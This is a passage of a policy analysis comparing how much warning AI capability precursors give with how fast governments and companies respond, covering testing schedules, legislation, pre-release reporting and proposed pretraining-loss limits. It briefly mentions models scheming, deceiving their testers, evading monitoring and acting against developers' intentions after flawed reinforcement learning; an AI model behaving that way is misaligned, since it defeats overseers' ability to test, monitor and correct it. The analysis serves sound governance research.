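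California was quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom had vetoed it that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost 23 months to put a weaker law into effect.

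Governments can set up a new body faster than they can pass a law. The UK announced a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 and turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) that November, just over six months later. AISI published its first test results in May 2024. It could start this quickly partly because it didn't need legislation, which also means it relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

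The White House accord has moved faster still, at least on paper. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. A task force followed within days and adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

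That gives the companies 93 days from signing to hire auditors, but nobody yet knows whether they will meet these deadlines. The accord is also nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. An earlier set of voluntary promises allowed more time. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, almost nine months later.

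Replacing technology that is already in use takes the longest. In December 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for encryption methods that would resist quantum computers. It published the first finished standards in August 2024. Its draft plan allows the older methods until 2035, so the whole change would take about 19 years.

That slow project helped against a danger its planners didn't have in mind. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December don't affect the new US standards, so organisations that had already switched were safe from them. The two companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, less than seven months after the announcement. An organisation with fewer engineers and older equipment probably couldn't switch that quickly.

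### What companies can do in days or weeks

A company that controls a model can restrict it immediately. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on the same day as Project Glasswing, the programme that limited access to the model. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public 63 days later, with safeguards.

OpenAI's cancelled release gained about as much time. The company dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public got a newer model within weeks of the planned launch. Withholding a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally.

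A company has to test a model before it can decide to withhold it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how long this takes. Comparing a model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks to check whether the model has a specific skill that experts think would remove an obstacle to serious harm. Simulating a whole attack, for example by giving novices laboratory tasks with and without the model, takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically instead of for every model.

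How often companies test matters as much as how long each test takes. The first versions of their safety frameworks set the intervals between tests partly by "effective compute", which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method.

| Company | Early interval for testing | More recent version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each doubling of effective compute (December 2023) | Tests before major deployments (April 2025) |
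| Google DeepMind | Each sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning (May 2024) | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next tests (2025) |
| Anthropic | Each fourfold increase, or six months of fine-tuning (October 2024) | Risk reports every three to six months (February 2026) |

The newer versions give companies more discretion over when to test. This may be sensible, because reasoning training can greatly improve a model without much more pretraining. But that discretion also makes it harder for outsiders to work out the longest a dangerous skill could go unnoticed.

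### From eight months' notice to one

The delays add up. For a government or the public, the notice left after a developer's testing and reporting is

usable lead time = lead time − wait for the next test − testing time − reporting time

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an optional template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, calls for full tests whenever effective compute has quadrupled and at least every six months. Under the template, the developer then publishes its report within two weeks of approving it internally or putting the model on sale, whichever is later.

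Suppose testing takes two weeks and reporting takes another two. A precursor can appear at any point between tests, so the wait for the next test averages half the interval between them.

| Lead time | Tests every | Average usable lead time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5½ months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | None | 3 months late |
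| 4 months | 3 months | 1½ months | None |

The lead time in the first row equals the time between the final of DARPA's hacking contest and Mythos Preview. With tests every six months, someone who needed three months to prepare would have enough time on average but not in the worst case. The third row shows what happens if progress doubles in speed and the testing schedule stays the same. It is also an example of Barnett and Thiergart's second scenario, in which the dangerous capability arrives after its precursor but before the next test.

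A safety buffer can make up for infrequent testing. The developer acts when a model comes within a certain distance of the dangerous level instead of waiting for it to get there. Pistillo and Stix describe one in Anthropic's 2024 policy, under which the company had to attest that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The buffer has to be at least

buffer = pace of progress × (test interval + testing and reporting time + response time)

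If a developer tests its models every six months, takes one month to test and report, and needs three months to put safeguards in place, the buffer has to cover ten months of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is about 12 points at the old pace of 14 points a year and 23 points at the faster pace of 28. GPT-4o and o3 are about 20 points apart, so at the faster pace a developer would have to start preparing when its model was further from the dangerous level than GPT-4o was from o3. Many warnings given that early would probably be false alarms. Testing every month would reduce the buffer to about 12 points even at the faster pace.

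### Lead times and response times side by side

| Interval | Type | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for a specific dangerous skill | Response | Typical | Days to about two weeks |
| White House accord to deadline for hiring auditors | Response | September to December 2026 | 3 months |
| Attack on HAWK to weaknesses in cryptography already in use | Lead time | July to December 2026 | 4 months |
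| First ARC-AGI-3 scores to human baseline, adapted setup | Lead time | March to September 2026 | 5 months |
| UK taskforce announced to institute founded | Response | April to November 2023 | 6 months |
| DARPA contest final to Mythos Preview | Lead time | August 2025 to April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPQA Diamond released to human baseline | Lead time | November 2023 to September 2024 | 10 months |
| SB 53 introduced to in effect | Response | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months |
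| DARPA contest semifinal to Mythos Preview | Lead time | August 2024 to April 2026 | 20 months |
| Convincing prototype to dependable public system | Lead time | Four cases, 2016 to 2025 | 27 to 51 months |
| MMLU released to expert score | Lead time | September 2020 to December 2023 | 39 months |
| EU AI Act proposed to enforceable for general-purpose models | Response | April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 months |
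| Call for quantum-resistant methods to first standards | Response | December 2016 to August 2024 | 92 months |

If a government had decided to act on AI hacking after the DARPA final in August 2025, a body set up as fast as the UK's would have existed by February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. A law that moved as fast as SB 53 would have taken effect in August 2026, four months after the model and just before attacks began to rise. A law as slow as the AI Act would take effect in November 2030.

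If legislators had started work on a California-style law at the time of the 2024 semifinal, it would have been ready with eight months to spare. But the only evidence then was a single real flaw. Most lead times long enough for legislation either start from similarly weak signals or date from before 2024, when models improved more slowly.

The comparison somewhat understates how useful laws are, because a broad law, once passed, applies to every later capability. The 63-month delay therefore affects only the first response. The comparison also slightly overstates how useful the fast measures are, because most are voluntary, and a company that can restrict a model in a day can also lift the restriction in a day.

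### The time before a capability spreads

Defenders still have time to prepare between the day a leading company first has a capability and the day almost anyone can use it. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a new ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner argued that keeping the ability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls, and that the time is better used to make society harder to harm.

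The length of the buffer depends mainly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the gap on benchmarks was 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, it used its capabilities index to estimate an average gap of about 3 months. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. In June 2026, AISI estimated that the gap for hacking was 4 to 7 months.

By that estimate, open models should match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. Four to seven months is long enough to repair known flaws, install updates and restrict access to important systems. It is too short to pass a new law, and much too short to replace a country's encryption.

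The buffer can also shrink without anyone deciding to release models sooner. If open models stay seven index points behind, the buffer is six months when all models improve by 14 points a year and three months when they improve by 28. Defenders can use only the part of the buffer that remains after they learn of the capability.

Some capabilities could cause harm before they spread. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, but that a model able to act on its own or deceive its testers could cause harm inside the company. A model could also cause harm before release if a foreign government stole its files during training. Toner's argument about misuse is persuasive, but for these other dangers the only useful lead time is the time before the capability first arrives.

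### Waiting for proof or acting without it

The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on early, limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened or be too late to prevent.

Governance responses can come too early or too late. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, didn't cover the type of model that the Act's most closely watched rules now address. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, didn't cover scheming, which researchers found in the company's later models. But anyone who waited for proof that AI could hack at expert level got it only on the day Anthropic announced that a model already could.

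The more burdensome a response is, the stronger the evidence for it needs to be. Suppose that one precursor in ten leads to a dangerous capability, that each precaution imposes 1 unit of burden, and that being ready prevents 20 units of damage. Responding to all ten signals then imposes 10 units of burden and prevents 20 units of damage. If being ready prevents only 5 units of damage, the burden is twice the damage prevented. Low-burden measures that are easy to reverse, such as extra testing, therefore make sense on weak evidence, while a ban on a type of model needs much stronger evidence.

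Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning. Military planners prepare for an attack that would be disastrous even when they disagree about how likely it is. The comparison supports making plans early, but it doesn't show when to carry out an expensive one.

### Rules that start at a threshold

Governments and companies can write rules now that apply only when a model reaches a set threshold, which lets them act early without imposing burdens early. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Company frameworks instead use thresholds based on ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

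The main objection, one of a kind Pistillo collects, is that thresholds are often too vague to trigger a response. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. A compute limit is precise, but it can miss a model that becomes dangerous through better methods.

Pistillo responds that standards bodies should agree on a list of precursory capabilities for each danger, so that different testers would reach the same conclusion. Formal standards can take years, as the encryption project showed, so he suggests that companies first reach a rough consensus through the Frontier Model Forum. That seems worth trying, though companies would then help choose the tests that restrict them.

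METR's template has a simpler version that developers could adopt now. Developers publish two sets of scores for each dangerous ability. A model that scores below the lower set almost certainly lacks the ability, and the higher set is the developer's best guess at what a model with the ability would score. A model that scores between the two sets off the early warning. Under the template, a developer must also stop frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough, so an unclear result leads to a pause by default.

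The lead time also depends on the choice of trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers are concrete, but by the time either is met, the capability has largely arrived. A government that needs a year to respond would need a trigger that comes about a year earlier.

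### Telling governments before release

Outsiders lose three or four months of notice when a company keeps a major model to itself. Pistillo and Stix propose giving most of that time back to governments by having developers report precursory capabilities to bodies like AISI as soon as internal tests reveal them. These bodies would then warn their counterparts in other countries.

In a 2024 survey of the rules, Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary agreements required companies to share such information before release. OpenAI published its safety report on o1-preview the day the model came out, but published its report on GPT-4o 86 days after that model's release. By contrast, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore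 come before training has finished. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, by default every three months.

A government file on which models are close to which dangerous abilities would attract spies and competitors. Pistillo and Stix argue that security should increase as a model gets closer to a dangerous ability, up to classifying the information if necessary. This would protect the information but slow sharing between countries and leave hospitals, banks and software maintainers uninformed. Governments would need a way to tell them to prepare without explaining exactly why.

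A report also helps only if somebody can act on it. Faster reporting is worthwhile, but more frequent testing adds more notice. In the worked example, sharing results immediately instead of after two weeks adds half a month, while testing every three months instead of every six adds a month and a half on average.

### Powers that exist before the emergency

Legislation is the slowest part of a response, so a regulator that already has legal powers can act sooner. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore start responding to a dangerous model as soon as it learned of one.

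Critics worry that officials could use such powers on weak evidence or for political reasons. The usual reply is to limit the powers, for example by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court extends them. Each safeguard adds some delay, but a few days of court review is much shorter than the year or more it takes to pass a law.

Governments can also lose powers they already have. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most capable models to report their safety test results to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. The September 2026 accord restored some commitments as voluntary ones. Executive orders can be issued and cancelled faster than laws like the AI Act can be passed or repealed.

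Legal powers are of little use without people who can run the tests. AISI had testers from the beginning but no power to compel companies, while the EU spent five years obtaining that power. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but requires collaboration with government. To respond quickly, a government probably needs both testers and legal authority. Building a testing team takes at least six months, and obtaining the authority takes a year or more.

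### Limits on pretraining loss

The proposals so far try to shorten the response, while Pachocki's would lengthen the lead time. He suggests that AI companies agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's measure is between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. Before crossing a limit, companies might have to develop, for example, a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

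OpenAI's loss would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at the pace METR measured before February 2026, but would take about seven weeks at the pace since then. Seven weeks is enough time to test a model but hardly enough to invent a new way of monitoring it, which is the argument for stopping at the edge.

Losses per token are hard to compare between companies because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by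 characters instead of tokens would fix this. Mowshowitz also argued on Don't Worry About the Vase that the numbers are useful at first even if they can't be compared between companies, because the path within each family of models matters most.

Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss are harder to answer. By his figures, reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker.

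His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly designed limit could make AI more dangerous while slowing its development.

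Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept much of this and still support a limit. As an extreme example of cheating, they describe a company building an excellent model that never produces the letter Z, which would make its measured loss infinite. They think auditors would catch anything so blatant, but subtler tricks, such as changing what the model trains to predict, could be hard to judge. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case the limit wouldn't work for long. They see this as a sign that the limit is incomplete rather than harmful.

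Larsen and colleagues worry most about what they call overhang, the buildup of better training methods that companies discover while the limit holds but aren't allowed to use in full. If the limit ends or somebody breaks it, companies could apply all of those methods at once. Loss would then fall very quickly, and people would get less warning than if there had been no limit. Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay is still worth having unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which would reduce the overhang but be much harder to check.

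Kaplan would measure three things in addition to loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers themselves, but a developer can calculate loss during pretraining, before there is a finished model to measure. Companies could use loss to decide when to slow down and test, and the results to decide whether to continue. They would have to agree on the tests before any of them reached the limit, and at the late-2026 pace they may have only a few months to do so.
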